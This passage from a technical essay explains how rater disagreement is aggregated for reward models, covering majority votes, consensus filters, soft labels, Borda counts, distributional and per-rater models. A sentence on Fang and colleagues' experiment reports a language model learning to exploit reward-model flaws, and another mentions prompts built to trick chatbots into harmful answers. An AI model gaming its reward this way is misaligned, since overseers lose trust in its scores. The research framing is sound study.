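If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and a rater is equally accurate on both, that rater's vote has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the rater's estimated accuracy. A rater who is right 99% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, and one who is right half the time has a weight of zero. A rater who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their vote for one reply counts as evidence for the other.

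Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, had a different problem in mind, namely crowd workers who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. In their model, as *What is the ground truth?* (2021) describes it, each rater has a level of trustworthiness, θ (theta). With probability θ the rater gives the true label, and otherwise the rater is "spamming" and answers from habit:

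P(answer) = θ × (1 if the answer is the true label, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × P(answer when spamming)

An answer that differs from the supposed true label can only be spam.

Suppose the ten raters judge many pairs of replies, shown in random order. They all agree on some pairs and split six to four on the rest, with the same six always in the majority. Both methods initially favor the six. The table shows each method's approximate results for each of the four, assuming a spammer picks each side equally often.

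| Share of pairs that divide the raters | Estimated accuracy of the four | Dawid–Skene weight | MACE trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.8 | 0 |

If half the pairs are contested, the four raters score the same as people who toss a coin. The six appear almost perfect, so a six-to-four vote is treated as nearly certain. *Optimal Fair Aggregation* classes raters who are clearly below chance as "adversarial", which would include the four in the last row.

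The four raters agree with one another on every contested pair, which distinguishes them from raters who answer at random. The standard Dawid–Skene model does not use this agreement, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Developers should therefore check whether the low-scoring raters agree among themselves before reducing anyone's weight.

### Consensus filters

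A consensus filter keeps an item only if the raters' answers are close enough. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) required raters' helpfulness scores for each of the two replies to a prompt to be within two points of each other on a five-point scale. This last step removed about 10% of the samples.

Their limit would remove every comparison that includes W if it were applied to all ten scores in the table of averages, because W's scores are three points apart. Only the comparison of M with P, on which all ten raters agree, would remain. From this item, the model would learn to prefer a mixture of comfort and advice to advice alone, but not whether comfort alone is better than the mixture. The raters disagreed on that question, and the model's preference there would depend on its earlier training.

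The HelpSteer2 procedure could also make a contested item look unanimous. Three raters scored each reply, and two more joined if the first three were far apart. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three ratings most in agreement. Any five people from two camps include at least three from the same camp, so for the promotion item this step would leave three identical scores, and the final filter would keep the item. If the raters were drawn at random from the ten, the surviving scores would come from the six about 74% of the time and from the four about 26%.

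The vendor also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. In all, about half of the ratings were left out of the dataset. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.79 after the final filter. The clearer guidelines may have produced some real improvement, but deleting disagreements raises agreement whatever their cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that individual preferences can make raters differ, and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

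The first public release left out the high-disagreement samples and combined the remaining ratings, so researchers who used it could not study these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings with the creators' support.

Filters can also change which kinds of behaviour a dataset contains. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, in which three crowd workers labelled each social-media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, the workers disagreed about 68% of the posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. At these rates, keeping only unanimous posts would cut the offensive share from 28% to 18%. A model would then train mostly on clearly hateful or clearly harmless posts, and on fewer of the rude remarks in between. In empathy data, a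 filter would probably keep more labels about practical advice, on which raters tend to agree, than about whether a reply conveys understanding.

### Whose labels survive

In an early study, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual raters. They calculated each rater's kappa with the majority label on eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets. For disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. When raters judged whether a text was positive or negative, more than 450 of 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority. The majority label represented raters much more evenly for joy.

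Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some of these raters may have been careless, so they tested whether agreement in the positive-or-negative task differed between social groups. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation inside each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the scores follow bell curves, there is a 55% chance that a randomly chosen White rater would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black rater. The reported test implies about 2,390 scores, but the dataset had only 1,481 raters, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once, which could make the result less certain than it looks. The study is better evidence that majority labels fit many individuals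 badly than that they favour one race.

*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) found that when a model's predicted distribution of answers was reduced to a single label, the worst-represented 10% of raters disagreed with that label every time. This was an extreme case, from a dataset with high disagreement.

The HateXplain analysis offers evidence that outvoted raters had often read the text. Workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half. This suggests that they saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. But a careless rater could also highlight an obvious slur, and Muhumuza and colleagues admit that three raters per post are too few to separate different thresholds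 from noise.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used DICES, a dataset with far more ratings per item, in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. For each demographic group, they fitted simple rules that predicted which replies most of its members would call unsafe, then compared these with rules for the whole pool. For most groups, some rules identified replies that most of the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

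In one disagreement about tact, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. But the rules could only mark replies as unsafe, so the analysis could find objections that the majority had overruled but not cases where a group was more tolerant than the majority.

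*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, says that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The evidence here supports the narrower conclusion that majority voting favours whichever norm is most common among the raters. In DICES, women were the larger gender group, and their rules were among those closest to the majority's.

### Where one label is enough

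These methods take little work and remove real errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a task with known true answers and a pool of twelve raters, two of them adversarial. With five raters per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels, simple reliability weighting 88.1% and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. Counting the questions in a reply and checking whether it contains advice are similar tasks, since they also have correct answers.

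Raters commonly make certain errors even when the subject is a matter of values. The DICES instructions asked raters about the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some had judged the whole conversation and marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. It is appropriate for a majority vote to overrule such ratings.

Filtering can also help general training. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), training a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,871 examples that had passed a consensus check by several evaluators improved its results on tests of following general instructions. The paper limits its conclusion to that setting, and following instructions leaves less room for differences in taste than comforting someone does.

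A safety rule may need a single answer because a system must either send a reply or block it, but developers still have to choose how many objections are enough to block it. Four of the ten raters find W patronising, so W passes if blocking requires a majority and fails if three objections suffice. M passes under either rule. The lower threshold may be better for a reply that might seriously hurt someone, but developers can apply it only if they have kept the individual ratings.

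## Soft labels and reward models trained on every rating

A soft label records the six-to-four split between W and P as 0.6 for W and 0.4 for P. The model learns to predict those shares, which a majority vote would discard, instead of a single winner.

### Training on the shares

The usual measure of error for such predictions is cross-entropy. For a choice between two answers it is:

loss = −[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

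Here s is the share of raters who chose the first answer, and q is the probability that the model gives to it. Training minimizes the loss. When s is 0.6, the loss is 0.98 at q = 0.9 and 0.69 at q = 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6 and so matches the raters' actual split. With a majority label, s is 1 and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

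In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a 60% chance that response W wins corresponds to a reward lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. With a majority label, no finite lead fits best, so W's lead grows until training stops or something else in training limits it.

Developers can get the same result without calculating shares by entering each rater's comparison separately. With the ten raters, the total loss is −[6 × ln(q) + 4 × ln(1 − q)]. This is ten times the soft-label loss, so the same q minimises it. Training on pooled comparisons is therefore equivalent to soft-label training, except that an item with ten raters counts ten times as much as an item with one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that if training instead uses one rater's label, picked at random for each item on every pass through the data, the loss equals the soft-label loss on average.

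The methods can still differ in practice, because training takes many small steps and random labels make those steps noisier. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared them on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. With all the votes available, the loss on new photographs was 0.728 for majority labels, 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for random single labels. The difference between the last two was not significant. With only five votes per photograph, single labels did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), though in only five training runs. Most photographs have a right answer, so we can learn about training methods from this experiment, but not about tact.

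Soft labels also avoid the drift that makes majority labels understate a minority's share. If three raters drawn at random from a pool split 60–40 label each item, the soft labels will average 0.6 over many similar items. Each individual label is crude because it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Soft labels, however, give careless answers as much weight as considered ones. The condolences for the dead dog also won by six to four, mostly because of workers who clicked without reading. Their soft label is therefore 0.6, as for W and P, and they get the same lead of 0.41. Developers still need to check their raters before counting their votes.

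Vote shares can be calculated in more than one way. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, trained a classifier on about 42,000 online posts, each with one to five judgements about whether it was hateful or offensive. They turned the votes into soft labels with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each vote count before calculating shares. A two-to-one vote then becomes 0.73 instead of 0.67, and a six-to-four vote would become 0.88 instead of 0.60. Compared with majority labels, these soft labels brought the predictions slightly closer to the raters' judgements and hardly changed accuracy. The classifier was still very confident about many posts that had divided the raters.

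*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports larger gains. Across three datasets of images and text, soft labels reduced the mismatch between predicted and actual shares by 32% on average. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, which is more informative than the reduced mismatch because a model trained to match the shares should match them better.

### The LeWiDi competition

LeWiDi, short for "Learning with Disagreements", is a competition for models that predict how raters will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and another was to predict particular raters' labels. Of the four datasets, those on sarcasm and irony are the closest to tact.

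| What raters judged | Items | Raters per item | Measure | Best score | Same prediction for every item | Random prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4–6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Whether an online reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | about 5 | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| How far two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
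| Whether one statement follows from another | 500 | about 4 | Manhattan | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

The Manhattan and Wasserstein distances are both 0 when a prediction is perfect. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of raters choosing each label. If a model predicts that 80% of raters will find a reply ironic and 60% do, it is wrong by 0.2 on "ironic" and by 0.2 on "not ironic", so the distance is 0.4. The Wasserstein distance, which suits ordered scales, measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 3, but the model predicts that everyone will choose 2, each predicted rating has to move by one point, so the distance is 1.

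Earlier editions scored predictions with cross-entropy, which makes scores hard to compare between items because a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous item but 0.67 on a six-to-four split.

The best system's sarcasm predictions were about three quarters of a point from the raters' scores. For irony, a distance of 0.422 means the predicted share of raters who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for always making the same prediction. Some of the remaining error is hard to avoid with only five raters. If 40% of a large pool would find a reply ironic, the share among five random members differs from 40% by 17 points on average. A prediction of exactly 40% would then have a distance of about 0.33.

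The three teams that ranked highest overall predicted each rater's answer and then counted the answers to get the shares. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that language models often predicted agreement about texts that looked simple but divided their raters. In one exchange, somebody recalls the time when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found this ironic. Another team, however, tied for first place on irony, with a distance of 0.428, without using information about raters. It trained directly on the soft labels with the Manhattan distance as its loss.

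### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Predicting how people will label a text does not settle which text a model should write. For that, a reward model has to put the replies on a single scale. When raters compare only W and P, a lead of 0.41 reproduces their split exactly. With all three replies, no set of rewards can reproduce the ten raters' choices. W would have to lead both M and P by 0.41, which would put M and P level, yet all ten raters prefer M to P. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model is a compromise:

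| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Probability in the best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| W against M | 60% | 42% |
| W against P | 60% | 78% |
| M against P | 100% | 82% |

In this model, M's reward is 0.31 points above W's, and W's is 1.24 points above P's. M gets the highest reward even though six of the ten raters prefer W.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general rule that explains this result. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, an old voting method that bears the name of the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others:

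| Reply | Against W | Against M | Against P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| M | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| P | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, when the loss is at its minimum, the rewards rank replies by their actual average win share. At that minimum, the average win share the model predicts for each reply equals its actual average. For M, the predictions are 58% against W and 82% against P, which average 70%. A reply with a higher reward also has a higher predicted average against the same set of replies, so its actual average must be higher too.

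Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards so that a single best solution always exists. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of replies equally common, and a model that can set the reward for each reply independently. Real datasets contain few comparisons per message, and a neural network that changes its reward for one reply also changes its rewards for similar ones. In their simulation, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, but the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. For real reward models, the theorem is better evidence of a tendency to follow the Borda count than of an exact match with its ranking. DPO has the same problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), because it changes how the reward is represented but not whose preferences count.

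If developers take a majority vote before training, the model instead ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. W beats both other replies, M beats only P, and P beats neither. The same ten people's ratings can therefore produce a model that ranks W first or one that ranks M first, depending on whether developers count votes before training. Developers may also be able to keep every rating and still respect majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a finding by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can make the ranking follow the majorities when these are consistent with one another. In the example, that would put W first again.

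### Replies that few people dislike

The Borda count favours replies that, like M, do reasonably well with everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability, which lowers the rank of polarising replies. They also note the classic criticism that the method can reward blandness. A model trained this way might learn to add a little sympathy and a little advice to every answer. The four raters would then avoid a reply they find patronising, but the other six would not get the plain comfort they like best.

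However, the Borda count measures only how often a reply loses, so it ignores how much the reply hurts. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for poorer students. The few who need the grants need the information badly, but a chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. The same could happen with a joke that nine raters slightly prefer to a plain reply and the tenth finds cruel. The joke wins 90% of the comparisons, and the tenth rater's pain counts no more than a mild dislike would.

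Better training cannot fully solve this, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank replies by average benefit. The Borda count gives that ranking if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every reply. This condition fails in the promotion example, where raters' opinions vary much more about W than about M. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) also constructs a case in which the Borda count does not choose a compromise option, even though that option has the greatest total benefit.

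The result also depends on which replies the developers include. W beats M by six to four when P is left out. Adding P, which no rater ranks first, gives M ten more wins and puts it ahead of W.

Near-copies among the candidate replies have a similar effect, and Halpern and colleagues warn that they are common because developers usually sample the candidates from a language model. Suppose the set contains M, P and four comforting replies that differ only in wording, and raters choose evenly between the four. Each comforting reply has an average of 0.54 and M has 0.52, so the comforting replies rank above M. A starting model that mostly writes comforting drafts could change the ranking in this way without any rater changing their mind.

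Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the six who prefer W falsely rank P above M, M's average falls to 0.4 and W comes first. Crowd workers have little reason to do this, but users who rate a product they depend on might.

### Clear winners on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on every rating learns where people disagree. If it does, its rewards for the two responses in a pair should be closer together when raters disagreed about the pair than when they agreed. The researchers built reward models on a language model with eight billion parameters, training some on combined labels and others on every rating. They then examined 500 unseen pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

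Even after training on every rating, the models scored one reply clearly higher than the other on contested pairs. In one model, trained to predict the combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, the two replies' rewards differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they disagreed. The average difference was 1.34 when each reply had at least one strong supporter, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

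This is consistent with the calculation for W and P, which concerns a pair in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree. Training on every rating made the Bradley–Terry models less decisive in general. On agreed pairs from MultiPref, the average probability they gave to their favoured reply fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

A single reward per reply also doesn't show whether raters are indifferent or divided when one reply scores only slightly higher than another. Developers might happily use either reply if nobody has a preference, but they would want to know if half the raters love one and half the other.

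### Rewards with a spread

Distributional reward models try to record the division by predicting a range of rewards for each reply. A mean-and-variance model, one of two kinds that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, describes the range with a bell curve. The mean is the reply's average reward, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows how much the reward differs between raters. The probability that A beats B is:

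P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. These values almost reproduce the ten raters' choices, which no set of single rewards could do:

| Reply | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.25 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0.01 |
| P | −0.05 | 0.01 |

W beats M 60% of the time and P 62% of the time, while M almost always beats P. W has the highest mean because a majority prefers it, and its large standard deviation shows that raters disagree about it. W comes first if the developers rank the replies by mean, but if they subtract 0.4 standard deviations from each mean as a precaution, M comes first and W comes last. They still have to decide how much a minority's objections should count, but they now make that decision explicitly.

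Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such caution on a dataset that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A cautious model, which scored each reply near the bottom of its predicted range, did so 13.4% of the time. The cautious model was slightly less accurate on ordinary questions of helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

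The cautious model was of the second kind, a categorical model, which divides the scale into steps and predicts a probability for each. It can therefore represent two separate camps of raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a version on raters' scores from 1 to 5, in effect using soft labels for whole replies. For W, the target would be 40% at 2 and 60% at 5. A bell curve with the same mean would peak near 3.8, even though every rater gave either 2 or 5.

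Zhang and colleagues also changed how the mean-and-variance model learns, so that it uses the strength of each preference and accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar replies alike. They used AUROC to measure how well each model identified strongly contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen contested pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair that raters agreed on. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

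| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, every rating | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
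| Categorical | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best distributional model beat the best Bradley–Terry model in the table by 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy, which is how often a model favours the reply that a rater chose. On MultiPref, a much larger reward model with single scores reached an AUROC of 0.494, which narrows the distributional model's advantage to 0.12. The distributional model's own AUROC of 0.615 means that it puts the two pairs in the wrong order 38.5% of the time, so developers can use it to find pairs worth a second look but not to certify that people agree.

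These results also suggest that the disagreement in the two datasets is not just carelessness. If raters had clicked at random on random items, the text would not help predict which pairs they disagreed on, and AUROC would stay near 0.5. It is higher, so the disagreement is partly predictable. But predictable disagreement does not have to come from different norms, because careful raters with one shared standard would also make more mistakes on confusing pairs.

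The categorical model's test for disagreement can miss divided opinions about tact. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. Nobody gives W a 1, so the product would be zero even though the ten raters are sharply divided.

### Fixing the scale

A further problem with mean-and-variance models is that different means and variances can produce exactly the same comparisons. If developers add five to every mean in the table for W, M and P, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by ten, the predicted choices stay the same. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem formally.

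Neither change affects the order of the three replies. The changes become a problem when developers compare the spread of replies to different messages, because raters never compare a reply to one message with a reply to another. The problem is worse when each message has only two replies, because a 60% win for W over P could mean that W divides people, that P does, or that both do.

Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels for each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and a reply has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second. On a bell curve, the thresholds are then one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. The method does not suit a reply like W, though. With thresholds of 3 and 4, the same 60% of raters put it above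 both, and no bell curve has equal shares above two different thresholds.

When built on one small language model and trained on MultiPref, the anchored reward models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better reply. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels scored 71.7%. On a second benchmark, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. This extra information, which none of the competing models had, may account for part of the improvement. The predicted spread therefore also depends partly on another model's ratings of quality.

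Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a language model, and scored its replies with a separate reward model. The scores soon fell under the majority-label model and the mean-and-variance model without anchors, as the language model learned to exploit their flaws. The soft-label model did not show the same rapid decline. This suggests that keeping the shares makes a reward harder to exploit, though no people judged the replies.

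A diffusion reward model doesn't require choosing the shape of the reward distribution in advance. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built one in *Diffusion Reward Models* by adapting the technique behind many image generators. The model starts with a random number and refines it in ten steps, guided by the message and the reply, until it becomes a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may form one cluster or several.

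Wang and colleagues compared these rewards with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the Wasserstein distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a method that predicts the same overall distribution for every reply. They did not include a categorical or mean-and-variance model in this test, so it does not show that diffusion represents disagreement better than simpler methods do. The model produced separate clusters for 63% of replies with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of replies whose ratings were all within one point of one another, so separate clusters are only a weak sign that people disagree.

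### From a distribution to one manner

Training the language model still requires reducing the distribution of predicted rewards to a single score. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used the mean. They also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing among several replies, which improved benchmark scores by less than half a point. With either method, training then favours the reply with the best score.

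Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of preference training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) sets how strongly the reward affects training. Suppose the starting model writes W, M and P equally often, and the rewards come from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model for the ten raters.

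| β | W | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

A small lead can therefore make the model give one reply almost every time. If W and P were the only replies, and W led by 0.41, a model trained with a β of 10 would give W 98% of the time and P 2%, although the raters split 60–40. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty for drifting and the trained model always gives the reply with the highest Borda count. Its behaviour then cannot reflect any disagreement among the raters.

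A low β preserves some variety, but which reply each person gets is random. At a β of 1, someone who finds pure comfort patronising would still receive W 38% of the time.

To match replies to people, the model would need to know who holds which view, which a distribution of rewards for each reply doesn't include. Six raters give W a 5 and four give it a 2, while four give P a 4 and six give it a 2. The two distributions don't show that the four who dislike W are the same four who like P. A reward model could predict both distributions perfectly and still not show whether the employee who has just lost a promotion shares those four raters' preference.

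## Models of individual raters

An individual-rater model records who gave each label, so it can learn which raters share a preference. It can then use any resemblance between those raters and a new person, such as the employee who lost a promotion.

### One output per rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues developed a design that many later studies build on. Their text encoder is a network that summarises a text as a list of 768 numbers. The model uses the same encoder for every rater but a separate small output layer for each, which turns those numbers into the probability that the rater will answer yes. With the ten raters from the promotion example, the model would encode reply W once and make ten predictions.

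Most raters label only some of the items, so training counts only the labels that exist. The loss for one item is:

loss = sum of −ln(probability given to the rater's actual answer), over the raters who labelled the item

Each label adjusts the shared encoder and the output layer of the rater who gave it, so the encoder learns from all the raters and each output layer learns from only one.

The main test used 27,665 social-media posts that 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that really were hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flagged):

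F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Design | F1, majority label | F1, individual raters' labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 21 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one output per rater | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

The shared design predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label, with almost no extra computation. It scored 63.2 on individual labels, but the table has no matching figure for the majority-trained model, so we can't tell how much better the separate outputs predict a dissenting rater's labels than a single prediction would.

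The ten predictions also show where raters are likely to disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues multiplied the predicted share of yes answers by the predicted share of no answers, which gives 0 for unanimity and 0.25 for an even split. The product averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it did not. A developer could use it to choose which items people should check.

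The design works badly for raters who have labelled few examples. In GoEmotions, 29 of the 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and some had never applied a particular emotion, so their output layers had no examples of it to learn from. With all 82 raters, the shared design outperformed the majority-trained model on only two of six emotions. With the 53 busiest raters, it did better on four, though most of these differences were within the range of variation between training runs.

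### Embeddings and earlier answers

A separate output layer for a yes-or-no question needs about 1,500 parameters per rater. A rater embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for one rater, can be much smaller. Training adjusts this list along with the rest of the model. The model joins the list to the numbers that summarise the text and passes both through a single output layer. The loss is the same as before, or the squared error if the model predicts a score. Raters who answer alike tend to end up with similar lists, so the model can apply what it has learned about one of them to another.

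Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a similar method. They put each rater's ID number in front of the text and trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to predict that rater's answer. Their data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, including the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. Including the ID considerably improved predictions for new texts when the rater was already in the training data.

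A language model can also pick up a rater's habits from the prompt. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe a system that works like this:

1. The prompt states the task and the rater's demographics.
2. It lists as many of the rater's earlier items and answers as will fit, in random order.
3. It ends with the new item.
4. The model gives a probability for each possible answer.

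They first trained a 12-billion-parameter model on more than 40 other datasets in this format, then on the training portion of each LeWiDi dataset. The loss was cross-entropy on the answers alone, so the model was trained to predict raters' answers rather than the texts they had read. For a yes-or-no question, the system submits the most probable answer. For a scale, it submits the median of the predicted distribution, because the median minimises the expected distance from the true score.

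### Predicting named raters

Sorensen and Choi's system won the part of the LeWiDi competition that asked teams to predict individual raters' answers. Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions of yes-or-no and category labels by the share that were wrong. They scored predictions of ratings on a scale by the average distance from the rater's actual rating, divided by the length of the scale. Lower scores are better.

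| What raters judged | Raters | Same answer every time | Best team | Winner's system | Winner without demographics | Winner with one earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Same meaning, −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

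For sarcasm, the winner's predictions were off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for always giving the most common rating. For irony, the winner got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with about 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team beat that strategy on irony by a statistically significant margin.

Part of any gain comes from reading the text. The last column gives a better idea of what the raters' own answers contribute, since that version was given only one of them. Giving the model more answers modestly reduced the error on the two datasets closest to tact, by about 0.15 points for sarcasm and 1.6 percentage points for irony.

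The improvements were much larger in the other two datasets, but there the same four people had labelled every item, giving the model several hundred answers from each. They had also explained their labels in writing, and the top three teams used the explanations. Few projects could collect this much data from every rater.

The system improved more on sarcasm than on irony, even though the sarcasm raters had given only about 29 training labels each and the irony raters about 120. Its prompt had room for all the sarcasm labels but only about 16 of the irony labels, so shorter items or a longer prompt might have helped with irony.

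### Clusters of raters who agree

When most raters have given few labels, a developer can pool the labels of people who usually agree. Belay and colleagues calculate kappa for each pair of raters on the items both have labelled, then treat 1 − kappa as the distance between them. For emotions, where a text can have several labels, they use the overlap between the two raters' sets of labels. A standard algorithm then sorts the raters into three or five clusters. A majority vote within each cluster usually decides its label for each item, and the model has one output per cluster instead of one per rater.

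They tested this on 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. The table gives average macro-F1 scores, calculated from the published results for the versions with a shared encoder. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the possible labels.

| Datasets | Majority labels | One output per rater | One output per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
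| Without three where the majority model appears to have failed | 57.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 |

The three exclusions matter because the majority-trained model probably learned nothing useful from those datasets. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, for example, 66% of texts are neutral. A model that labels every text neutral gets an F1 of 2 × 0.66 / 1.66, or 0.80, for that label and 0 for the other two, which averages 26.5 on a scale of 100. The majority-trained model also scored 26.5. Without the three datasets, clustering gained about six points over majority labels and three over one output per rater. Clustering did worse than one output per rater on four of the 15 datasets.

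These gains don't show that clusters preserve minority views, because Belay and colleagues compared the majority vote among the cluster outputs with the original majority label. A model could score perfectly on this test and still mispredict the ratings of everyone who was outvoted.

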